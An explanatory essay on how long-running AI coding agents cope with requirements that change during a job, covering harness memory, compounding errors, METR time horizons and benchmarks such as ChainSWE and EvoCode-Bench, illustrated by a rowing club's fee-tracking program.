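# Long-running AI agents and changing requirements: the obstacles in present systems and the role of human direction

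## What it means for an agent to work for a long time on a changing task

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model takes in text that describes its situation and produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a command that opens a file or runs a program. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and queries the model again, until the work stops. Engineers call this software the harness. It also supplies the tools, stores files and selects the text that the model receives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

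People now give agents jobs that last for hours or days. Researchers call such a job a long-horizon task if it needs many steps and the success of later steps depends on earlier ones. Evaluators often express its length as the time a skilled person would need. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of the field, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against confusing a task's horizon with the amount of text a model can take in at once, or with whether a system keeps information from one session to the next. The three vary independently. A harness can help a model with a short context complete a long task by summarising as it goes, and a system with an enormous context has no long-term memory if every session starts blank.

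Long jobs also tend to change along the way. The specification, the statement of what the finished work must do, is seldom complete at the start. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed programming tasks from records of real developers working with agents. In 87.6% of the tasks, the developer added, clarified or revised requirements after the opening message, and roughly 14% of tasks ran over several sessions. The study left out trivial edits, so the share among all requests is probably lower. *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes the same pattern in research programming, where the person reveals the intended system bit by bit.

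### One job over three days

Suppose the treasurer of a rowing club asks a coding agent on Monday morning for a program that reads the bank's export file and lists the members who have not paid their fees. The treasurer mentions that junior members pay half.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the agent's working folder and permissions, and finally the treasurer's message. The model replies with a tool call that lists the files in the folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. Over the next three calls, the model opens the bank file, writes a program and runs it. The program crashes, the harness adds the error message to the prompt, and the model edits a line. After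 forty such rounds, the model tells the treasurer that the program is ready instead of making another tool call. That message ends the turn, whether or not the program works. The treasurer looks at the list and explains that "not paid" means more than thirty days late, and the loop starts again.

The model stores nothing between those rounds. Its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, normally stay fixed afterward. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore describe language models as memory-less functions. The harness provides the continuity. In Codex, it resends the whole record with every call, so the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of calls. If each call adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the 200th prompt holds 200,000 tokens, and the harness has by then sent about 20 million. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation but doesn't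 shorten the prompt.

On Tuesday, the treasurer now wants the program to email reminders to late payers. By midday the record is close to the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens, including output, that a model can use in one call. Codex then compacts the record, replacing it with a much smaller set of items. An early version used only a written summary. The current version also includes an encrypted item that is meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation, but the treasurer could not read it.

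Something has to be dropped, so suppose it is the remark about juniors. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that such techniques involve irreversible decisions about what to keep, and that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. The usual protection is external memory, meaning notes, files or databases outside the model that the agent can write to and read later. The agent can still apply the rule "juniors pay half" after compaction if it wrote the rule in a notes file on Monday and opens the file on Tuesday. Anthropic also keeps the full session log outside the context window, so that the harness can fetch earlier parts of it. Another option is a context reset, in which the harness clears the window and starts a new agent that relies entirely on a written handoff to continue the work.

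On Tuesday evening the club's committee objects to the emails. The treasurer tells the agent to drop them and produce a printable list for the notice board.

On Wednesday the treasurer asks who still owes money. Somebody downloaded a newer bank file overnight, but the record still contains Monday's output. This harness puts no times on messages, so the agent can't tell from the prompt whether the question came ten seconds or two days after that output. An agent that answers from the old list will name people who have since paid. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) calls this temporal blindness, the failure to account for the real time that passes between messages and actions. Temporal blindness can also lead an agent to look up again something that hardly ever changes. Code goes stale in the same way. *Turning Interaction History into Execution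 State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in an agent's raw record marks which of its observations still describe the current project.

Later that day the treasurer sees that the list charges juniors the full fee, and complains.

### Four kinds of change

After the opening request, four of the treasurer's messages bear on the specification in different ways. The remark about thirty days is a clarification, because the treasurer wanted the same thing all along and only the agent's information has changed. The emails are an added requirement. The instruction to drop them in favour of a printed list replaces that requirement with another. The complaint about juniors is a correction. The treasurer is pointing out that a requirement stated on Monday is unmet, so the agent has to change the code but not the specification.

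*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between new requirements and corrections. "Evolution feedback" adds or clarifies requirements, and "completion feedback" reports that a stated requirement has not been met. In an example from the drawing program Excalidraw, a user's first request for connecting lines that reroute when someone drags a shape is evolution feedback. If the user later reports that the line stays where it was, that is completion feedback. Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing what the user asked for earlier, as well as reading the message itself. If the treasurer had not mentioned juniors on Monday, Wednesday's complaint would have added a requirement, and the agent would not have been at fault.

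Withdrawals make the bookkeeping harder than additions do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, write the specification after message *t* as a set of requirements *M*<sub>t</sub> that follows the rule

*M*<sub>t</sub> = (*M*<sub>t−1</sub> \ *D*<sub>t</sub>) ∪ *A*<sub>t</sub>

where *D*<sub>t</sub> holds the requirements that the message cancels and *A*<sub>t</sub> those that it brings into force. When the treasurer asks for emails, *D* is empty and *A* contains the emails. When the committee objects, *D* contains the emails and *A* the printed list. For the complaint about juniors both sets are empty. (In the tasks that Feng and colleagues built, requirements only accumulate, so *D* is always empty.)

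The specification can shrink even though the conversation only grows. Wu and colleagues conclude that neither remembering everything nor following the latest message is enough for an agent. An agent that acts on everything in the record keeps sending emails that are no longer wanted, while one that acts only on the newest message prints a well-formatted list with the wrong fees.

Clarifications fit the formula less neatly, because they settle what an existing requirement means. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) accommodates them with a richer scheme, which breaks a specification into "requirement atoms". Each atom records the requirement's settings, its scope, its status (whether it still applies), any open ambiguity, and evidence about whether earlier work implemented it. A clarification resolves an ambiguity, an alteration changes the settings, scope or status, and a correction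 concerns only the evidence of implementation.

### The argument from three obstacles

There is an argument that agents of the present kind are badly placed to do such work. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Long work on a changing specification needs memory that the agent can revise, skill that transfers to new demands, and a sense of elapsed time.
2. Present architectures lack these.
3. So such work is implausible for now.
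4. In the meantime, people should direct the agents.

In a 2025 workshop talk, *Longer-Horizon Task Training*, the AI researcher Jason Weston named three core challenges for long-horizon agents: handling long context and memory, generalising to new environments and tasks, and credit assignment. Credit assignment is difficult because rewarding only the final outcome of a long run gives little indication of which steps deserved the reward. The point about time comes from Cheng and colleagues.

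The rowing club example already includes problems with memory and time. A problem with transfer would arise if the bank switched to a file format that was not in the model's training data. With fixed weights, the model would have only the skills it had on Monday and what it could learn from the prompt.

The first step requires all three abilities together, so a lack of any one would block the work. The argument is therefore strong if all three are really needed, and it depends heavily on what counts as a "lack".

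The claim that agents cannot do this work can mean that the architecture rules it out, whatever anyone builds around it (the strong reading), or that present systems do it unreliably (the weak reading). One well-documented success, on a specification that really changed and with somebody other than the agent checking the result, would refute the strong reading. It would barely affect the weak one, which is about how often agents fail. No number of failures can establish the strong reading, because the next model or harness may do better.

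The strong reading also depends on what "architecture" covers. If it means the model alone, the reading is close to true by definition as far as memory goes, because a model that keeps nothing between calls cannot use information from an earlier call unless the prompt contains it. But nobody deploys the model alone. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how language models answer questions about time, states the strong view clearly. It attributes agents' failures over long conversations to "architectural constraints", because transformers (the network design behind most current language models) lack a persistent working memory for time. To remedy this, the survey proposes adding a store of events indexed by time, a module that tracks the timeline, and a check of new answers against the store. A programmer could put all of that in the harness without changing the transformer. The passage therefore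 supports the much weaker claim that a bare transformer needs help.

A further distinction is between limits of the model and limits of the harness. By default, agents get no signal of the time. This is a limit of the harness and is easy to remove, because the software can write the clock time at the head of each message. Responding sensibly to the fact that two days have passed, however, depends on the model. Memory also depends on both, since the harness determines whether the rule about juniors is in the prompt and the model determines whether the program obeys it. Transfer is harder to handle in the harness. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) holds that stored experience lets agents refine their strategies without retraining, but it also lists a limited capacity to learn new tools as a weakness of the models themselves, and a manual in the prompt only helps a model that can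 use it.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's ability to work for a long time depends mainly on the model or on the harness around it. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* that the harness is what lets an agent keep working without forgetting. They argue that a long enough job outlasts the context window, the running process, the interval between human checks, and the time until some component breaks. Better models and longer windows extend these limits but don't remove them, so whatever the agent needs must be stored in files. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training models for very long tasks, argues that managing the context and retrieving old material help but don't improve the agent's intrinsic ability.

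I think these positions are compatible up to a point, because files can keep a job going for a week without ensuring that the agent makes good decisions.

 Chen and colleagues list the split between model and harness among the field's open measurement problems.

The division of work between model and harness also changes from one model to the next. In a post on harnesses for long-running applications, Anthropic describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. The engineers added context resets to the harness, then removed them when the next model they used, Opus 4.5, largely didn't have the problem. Anthropic says that every part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date.

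### What a person can contribute

The argument ends by recommending a human in the loop, a person who takes part while the agent works. That can mean several things.

A person can set requirements, including what will count as finished. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a guide for users, contrasts a weak goal (implement the plan in this file) with a stronger one (port this software library, keep its public interface compatible, and use the original tests to check success). With the stronger goal, the agent has something to test its work against while the person is away.

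A person can answer an agent's questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests how agents handle incomplete requests. The agent inspects the materials and asks a client, played by another AI agent, about whatever is unclear or missing. It may start building only after the questions are over. Knowing when to ask is a separate skill. Under the scheme in *Take It From Here*, the agent decides whether to act, when the record contains enough to determine what the person wants, or to ask for clarification, when something critical is missing.

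A person can correct the work, as the treasurer did over the juniors' fees, or approve or refuse particular actions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that checks for unanswered messages every thirty minutes and drafts replies, but sends nothing without approval. Nijkamp and colleagues reserve listed types of decisions for the person in charge, and store that person's answers as standing decisions that the agent consults each time it resumes work.

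Some of this direction makes up for the three obstacles, and some of it has nothing to do with them. An agent with better memory might not need the treasurer to repeat that juniors pay half. But no improvement in memory, transfer or timekeeping would have told the agent what "not paid" means, because only the treasurer knew. So people might have good reason to direct agents even if the second step of the argument were false.

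The recommendation also depends on a premise missing from the four steps, that the person will notice what has gone wrong in time to act on it. The treasurer noticed the problem with the juniors' fees on a list short enough to read.

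## Whether length alone makes agents fail

A long job gives an agent more chances to make a mistake than a short one. That alone could cause many of the failures that people attribute to poor memory or weak transfer, so it makes sense to ask how much length accounts for before blaming anything else.

### Compounding errors

If a job takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and nobody repairs them, then the chance of a flawless run is *p*<sup>n</sup>. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and a chance below 1% of completing 500.

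Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for the length. If *s* is the chance of success that one is willing to accept, the agent can take on a job of about

*H*<sub>s</sub> ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps. At 99% accuracy, the agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. At 99.5% the figure is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. So once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the job. On a test of single steps, the move from 99% to 99.9% would look like progress running out (this is the illusion in the paper's title), yet the agent could now do ten times as much work.

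The formula sets no maximum length for a job. It only shows how accurate the steps must be for a job of a given length, and only while its assumptions hold. It usually appears in more pessimistic arguments, though. A 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions and included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

In real work, length alone mostly doesn't make agents fail, because they can repair many of their mistakes. When the rowing club's program crashed on Monday, the agent read the error message, edited a line and continued. If an agent catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. This calculation ignores the extra work that repairs take. The agent also has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. Charging juniors the full fee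 didn't cause a crash, so running the program again would never have exposed that mistake.

Errors also come in clusters. An agent that understands half of its projects perfectly and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half has an average error rate of 1%, but it completes 57% of its 100-step jobs, compared with 37% if every step had a 1% chance of error. Clustering can do harm too, since a faulty function from step 10 may spoil everything the agent builds on it. If one mistake counts as failure, the job has already failed at step 10, so the spoiled steps don't change the success rate. They lower it only when the agent could otherwise have recovered.

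### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a task agents can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the human time, and it uses estimates for the rest. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's probability of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the human time at which it is 80%.

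A two-hour horizon means that an agent has about even odds of completing tasks that would take a newly hired professional, with little background on the project, two hours. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can run unattended, which METR warns against. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

Measured time horizons have risen quickly. METR estimates a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, reports about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Opus 4.6, which followed within three months. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take this number literally, because the test suite has few very long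 tasks and their human completion times are guesses more often than those for shorter tasks.

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The next month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. It published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's original paper of March 2025, the doubling time was seven months.

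The trend is more certain than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the results, carrying through the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people's times differ. In March 2026, METR (2026) also reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

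METR designed the tasks in its time-horizon suite to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The specification doesn't change during a task. A time horizon of a week is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a week of work for a client, such as a rowing club's committee, that may change its requirements partway through.

### Tasks of the same length

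METR's results can also be used to check whether agents fail in the pattern expected from compounding. In one example, the tasks take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. The GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If agents failed only because errors compound, with a slip equally likely at any moment, each of these tasks would be close to a coin toss, and all six attempts would have the same result only about 3% of the time (or up to about 7% at the ends of the range, where the odds are less even). Instead, the results were uniform on two-thirds of the tasks. Human time is only a rough proxy for the number of steps an agent takes, so some of the spread may come from tasks that are longer for the agent than for a person. But the differences in length would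 have to be very large to turn near-even odds into near-certainties. More likely, the tasks differ in whether they contain something the model can't do.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Between about two and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for AI hardly rises. By comparison, if the number of steps were proportional to human time and each step carried the same risk of failure, an agent that succeeded on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relation is close to linear, so an improvement from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than one from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold.

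The biggest gap is between METR's tasks and office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal figures from a Google model card and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam estimates that METR's chart would imply horizons at 80% success 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal reports that the observed horizons are about 16 and nine minutes, respectively. I would treat these ratios with caution because the expected values are extrapolated from a general index of model capability rather than measured by METR, and some staff requests may be impossible for anyone. Still, even a much smaller gap would be hard to explain by length, because the comparison is between tasks of the same length.

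According to METR's notes on Mythos 5, the model also occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. One such mistake at the start can ruin a job of any size, even if the agent does everything afterwards perfectly.

### An experiment on execution alone

Testing the effect of length alone requires a task in which every step is equally easy. Sinha and colleagues built one using addition. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" stands for 12 and "chair" for −40, the sequence river, chair, river should produce totals of 12, −28 and −16.

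This separates execution from planning. The words determine each next step, so the models have nothing to plan, and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge they need. They only have to look up entries and add, and they were much more accurate at either task alone than at both together.

The main experiment used seven open models, four from the Qwen3 family and three from Gemma 3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But by the fifteenth turn, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce that result. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

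But step accuracy, the *p* in the compounding formula, fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn on its own, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. By this measure too, the models got worse. Either the longer text lowered accuracy whatever it contained, or the models' earlier errors made new ones more likely.

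To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones in the same format, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which must be an effect of the longer context. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to predict a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

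Larger models avoided most of the decline caused by length alone, but not the decline caused by earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did better. The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were no worse at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, removing the earlier turns from the prompt also helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

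Self-conditioning is the finding people tend to remember from this paper, but it can't explain why flawless runs become rare, because a flawless run has no errors in its history to imitate. That decline must come from the ordinary error rate and the longer context. Self-conditioning takes effect after the first mistake, leading an agent that might have recovered to make more.

A final experiment gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Taking a majority vote among several quick answers made little difference, so the improvement came from working through the sum in order.

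All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several generations of successors. Any coding agent would also use a short program to add up numbers. Sinha and colleagues did find self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping. But they say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and that their results describe current models, not inherent properties of transformers. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that the architecture rules out long work. If anything, it counts against that claim, since a change in training removed the most distinctive failure.

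Later work supports the broader point that the content of a history matters as well as its length. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of models playing repeated games in which each player is tempted to exploit the other. After cooperation broke down, the experimenters replaced the record of play with a cooperative one, keeping the prompt the same length, and much of the cooperation returned.

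A coding agent that uses a thinking model may be able to disregard wrong answers earlier in its transcript, but it still has to deal with wrong code in the files it is working on.

### Comparing a long task with its own parts

Peng and colleagues begin by criticizing how researchers read benchmarks. An agent that completes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time should complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41). A benchmark result of 41% therefore needs no special explanation, but a result of 10% does.

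Success may fall as tasks grow for three reasons. Longer tasks have more stages that must go right, even if no stage is harder than before. They may also contain harder stages. Finally, earlier work may make later stages harder, for example because the transcript has become distracting or an early edit has damaged the project. A plot of success against task length does not separate these effects.

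Their remedy is to split the long task into stages, each with its own test of completion, and to run the same agent on each stage from a prepared checkpoint at which the earlier stages are already done. In the rowing club's case, a tester would give the agent a correct program for finding late payers and ask only for the printable list. If *q*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's success rate on stage *i* under these conditions, the prediction for the whole task is the product

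*P*<sub>expected</sub> = *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>n</sub>

The tester then lets the agent do the whole task in one go, records how often it succeeds, and computes the horizon residual:

Γ<sub>H</sub> = ln(*P*<sub>expected</sub> / *P*<sub>observed</sub>)

For the four repairs with 10% observed success, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its performance on the parts predicts. A residual near zero means its performance on the parts accurately predicts its success on the whole task. The residual can be negative if the agent learns something useful along the way or fixes its earlier mistakes.

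A tester can also compare success at each stage in the two conditions to see where the shortfall appears. The shortfall may have begun earlier, since damage from the first repair might not surface until the third. The residual also does not identify the cause. To find it, Peng and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, for example by clearing the context at intervals or replacing the agent's code with correct code, and measuring again.

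The method needs a lot of runs. With 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 at the whole job, the paper's approximate variance formula gives a 95% interval for that residual of roughly 0.5 to 2.3, or from less than twice to ten times as bad as predicted. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from how rarely the agent succeeds at the whole job. If it almost never succeeds, as on the longest and most interesting jobs, the residual is close to useless.

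The checkpoints are also hard to choose, because an agent may solve the first stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the prepared starting point for the second. The stage scores then don't describe any single possible run. Stating each stage's goal also gives the agent information it wouldn't have had in the full task.

The position paper *Benchmarking the Residual* draws its best evidence from two benchmarks by other researchers. One of them, ChainSWE, arranges 304 real software bugs from 54 projects into 100 chains. Agents fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when they began each one from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes.

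The two conditions used the same bugs but differed in whose earlier fixes the code contained, so harder bugs can't explain this drop. Simple compounding of errors can't explain it either, because the score is an average per bug and doesn't require a whole chain of fixes to succeed. An agent whose errors were independent would fix the same share of bugs in both conditions.

Even so, inherited damage accounts for only part of the failures. In ChainSWE's baseline setting, agents that continued from their own changes failed 663 times on bugs after the first in a chain. In 318 of those cases, just under half, the same system had solved the bug when it started from correct code. In the other 345 it had not, so repairing the inherited code would not obviously have helped. Some of the 318 failures were probably due to chance, since an agent that solves a bug on one attempt may fail on the next.

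SWE-Milestone, the other benchmark, has 98 project milestones in seven code repositories. Agents score around 80% or more when they attempt each milestone on its own, starting from a prepared version of the code, but the best score for continuous work is 38.03%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one agent fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Peng and colleagues do not call this difference a residual, because nobody has combined the separate scores along the dependencies between milestones.

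Dependencies between stages matter more than the amount of work. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renamings with a change to a database's structure that the agent must carry through storage, interface and client program. The renamings have more stages, but a mistake in one does not affect the others. METR similarly does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task.

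If every stage has to go right, length alone makes complete success rare on long jobs, even when the model has no special defect. An agent with a perfect memory and a clock would also succeed less often as jobs got longer, so a falling success curve is poor evidence for the argument from three obstacles. Showing that memory in particular causes the failures requires comparisons like ChainSWE's, which keep the work the same and change only what the agent must carry forward.

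## Remembering a specification that arrives in pieces

*When the Specification Emerges*, by Yan and colleagues, reports an experiment on specifications that corresponds to ChainSWE. The same agent built the same research code twice, once from a complete description and once from a conversation that revealed the description bit by bit.

### The same design at once or in sixty requests

They picked 20 machine-learning papers at random from two 2025 conferences and had a language model turn each one into a conversation. The model first wrote out the paper's method in full. It then split the method into components that someone could look for one by one in a program, such as a formula or a connection between two modules. There were 371 components in total. Finally, the model invented a history for each project, of 10 to 20 versions from a vague idea to the published method, and wrote the requests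 a researcher might make to get from each version to the next, about 57 per paper. The coding agent receives the requests in order and never sees the paper.

After the agent finishes, a language-model judge looks for each component in the code and scores it from 0 to 4. A component gets 0 if the code doesn't attempt it, 1 if the attempt is wrong, 2 if it is simplified, 3 if it differs in form but is equivalent, and 4 if it matches the intended formula and its place in the design. On a sample of 120 scores, the judge agreed exactly with one human annotator 92% of the time and with another 87% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88%).

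The second measure is the dependency integration ratio, or DIR. Of all the functions and classes that the project's separate modules offer to the rest of the program, it is the share that later code actually uses. The overall score gives the two measures equal weight:

score = ½ × (mean component score / 4) + ½ × DIR

Yan and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on all 20 papers under both conditions. In the comparison condition, the agent got the whole paper in its first prompt.

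| Agent | Specification | Mean component score (0–4) | DIR | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | in pieces | 2.72 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Claude Code | all at once | 3.03 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Codex | in pieces | 3.24 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Codex | all at once | 3.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Claude Code did better with the whole paper in 16 of 20 cases, and Codex did in 14. Neither result is likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0003 and *p* = 0.012).

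Most of the loss is in reuse, though. DIR accounts for about two-thirds of Claude Code's overall gap and nearly all of Codex's. Codex implemented the individual components just as faithfully from scattered requests as from the paper, which is evidence against the claim that present architectures can't retain a specification spread over sixty messages.

Low reuse is harder to interpret because DIR would fall in two different cases. The agent may have forgotten a module and written the same thing again. But a project that grows out of a vague idea also collects modules for ideas that the researcher later replaced, and a good final program would leave those modules out.

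One example does look like forgetting. The paper describes a neural network for modelling large biological molecules. By turn 40 of 97, the conversation had established that each layer should update a set of scalar features (using the sum of two contributions), the coordinates and a further set of features. The agent implemented this design in a separate file. When it assembled the final model, it wrote a new version instead of using that file, which was still in the project. The new version left out the coordinate update and replaced the sum with two separate paths. The judge gave the component a 2. The same product kept all three updates and got a 4 when it had the whole paper in its prompt.

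The two conditions differ in more than timing. Yan and colleagues found that 358 of the 371 components were both settled in the conversation and recoverable from it by a competent agent. But on average the conversations stated only two-thirds of a paper's components outright. The agent had to infer the others, often from several messages, while the comparison agent could read the published method. Some of Claude Code's loss may therefore come from wrong guesses rather than from forgetting. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by keeping the final set of requirements identical, whether the agent gets it at the start or in stages.

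The share of the agents' own tests that passed correlated only weakly with the overall score, probably because an agent writes tests for the program it has built, which may not be the one the user described.

### When a new requirement replaces an old one

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on programs whose requirements conflict over time, using 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. The agent keeps its files and its session for all 5 to 15 rounds of a task, whereas some other benchmarks start each request in a fresh conversation. After each round, hidden tests check every requirement that still applies. The first failure ends the attempt, and the remaining rounds score zero.

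Each of 13 agents made four attempts at every task, and the multi-round score credits a round if any of the four got through it. The single-round score comes from a different set-up, in which the agent gets one try at each round and starts from a reference solution to all the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best multi-round score, 54.0, against a single-round score of 76.7. GPT-5.5 scored 52.4 and 74.4. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest single-round score of all, 78.9, but managed only 44.0 over multiple rounds. For 12 of the 13 agents, the single-round score was higher by 22 to 40 points. (All of these models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since come out.)

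The scoring rule would produce a gap even if the quality of an agent's earlier code had no effect on its later work, though Shen and colleagues largely attribute this gap to the difficulty of working in that code. Suppose an agent always has a 76.7% chance of passing a round and must pass each round to reach the next. On a nine-round task, which is about the average length, a single attempt would score about 33. The best of four attempts would score about 69 if the attempts failed independently, and less if they tended to fail at the same places. Opus 4.7's score of 54.0 lies between these figures, so the compounding chance of failure could account for it alone.

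Shen and colleagues also report that when agents started from the reference solution instead of their own code, they could solve 57% of the rounds they had previously failed. This share rises from 15% in the first round to over 80% beyond the twelfth. However, the number of failures counted also rises, from 886 in round 1 to 2,931 in round 7. Because an attempt ends at its first failure, the count must include rounds that the agents never reached. ChainSWE is better evidence that agents' own code holds them back, because it scores every bug separately. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 320 successive requests for 32 web applications, also supports this conclusion. Across 14 models, integrating new work with earlier functions was consistently harder than adding new functions.

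EvoCode-Bench adds requirements that replace earlier ones. Every task includes at least one correction and one "conflict", a round that overturns an assumption behind the earlier work. From then on, tests for the new behaviour replace tests for the old. In one 15-round task, the agent builds a program that processes tables of data and at first stores checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed) in separate files. Round 5 moves the checksums into the program's main list of outputs and changes how the program calculates them. Round 10 renames the field that holds them. Round 15 changes a different set of codes, used for comparing rows. An agent that gets round 15 right but brings back the separate checksum files still fails.

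It seems rare for a requirement to be withdrawn without being replaced. Shen and colleagues mention such withdrawals only for the four tasks whose requirements are kept in a document that can lose an item between rounds.

In the first three rounds of a task, agents passed 43% of the rounds that only added requirements, 32% of those with corrections and 25% of those with conflicts. Part of this difference comes from the first round, which agents pass most often and which counts as an addition because there is nothing yet to correct or overturn. Rounds 2 and 3 alone average about 32% across all types, so agents probably still pass rounds with conflicts less often, but by a smaller margin. From round 4 on, the pass rates for the three types differ by less than three percentage points.

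When agents failed a conflict round, the main cause in 72% of cases was that they had not implemented something required. In another 15%, the main cause was that the program still showed the old behaviour, though this figure is rough because the published percentages fit 7 cases out of 47. The two causes also overlap, since a program that still writes the old checksums will often lack the new ones. Even so, agents in this benchmark usually fail because they don't get the new requirement working, rather than because they keep following a cancelled one.

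### How a requirement gets lost

In the rowing club's project, the treasurer said on Monday that juniors pay half, but Wednesday's list showed the full fee for them. This could have happened in several ways.

The rule about juniors may still have been in the prompt when the agent wrote the faulty code. The prompt would also have held long stretches of file contents, command output and error messages. If the latest request was about the layout of a printed list, it would not have directed the model to the rule. Sinha and colleagues found that longer contexts lowered accuracy even on simple additions, although larger models were mostly unaffected.

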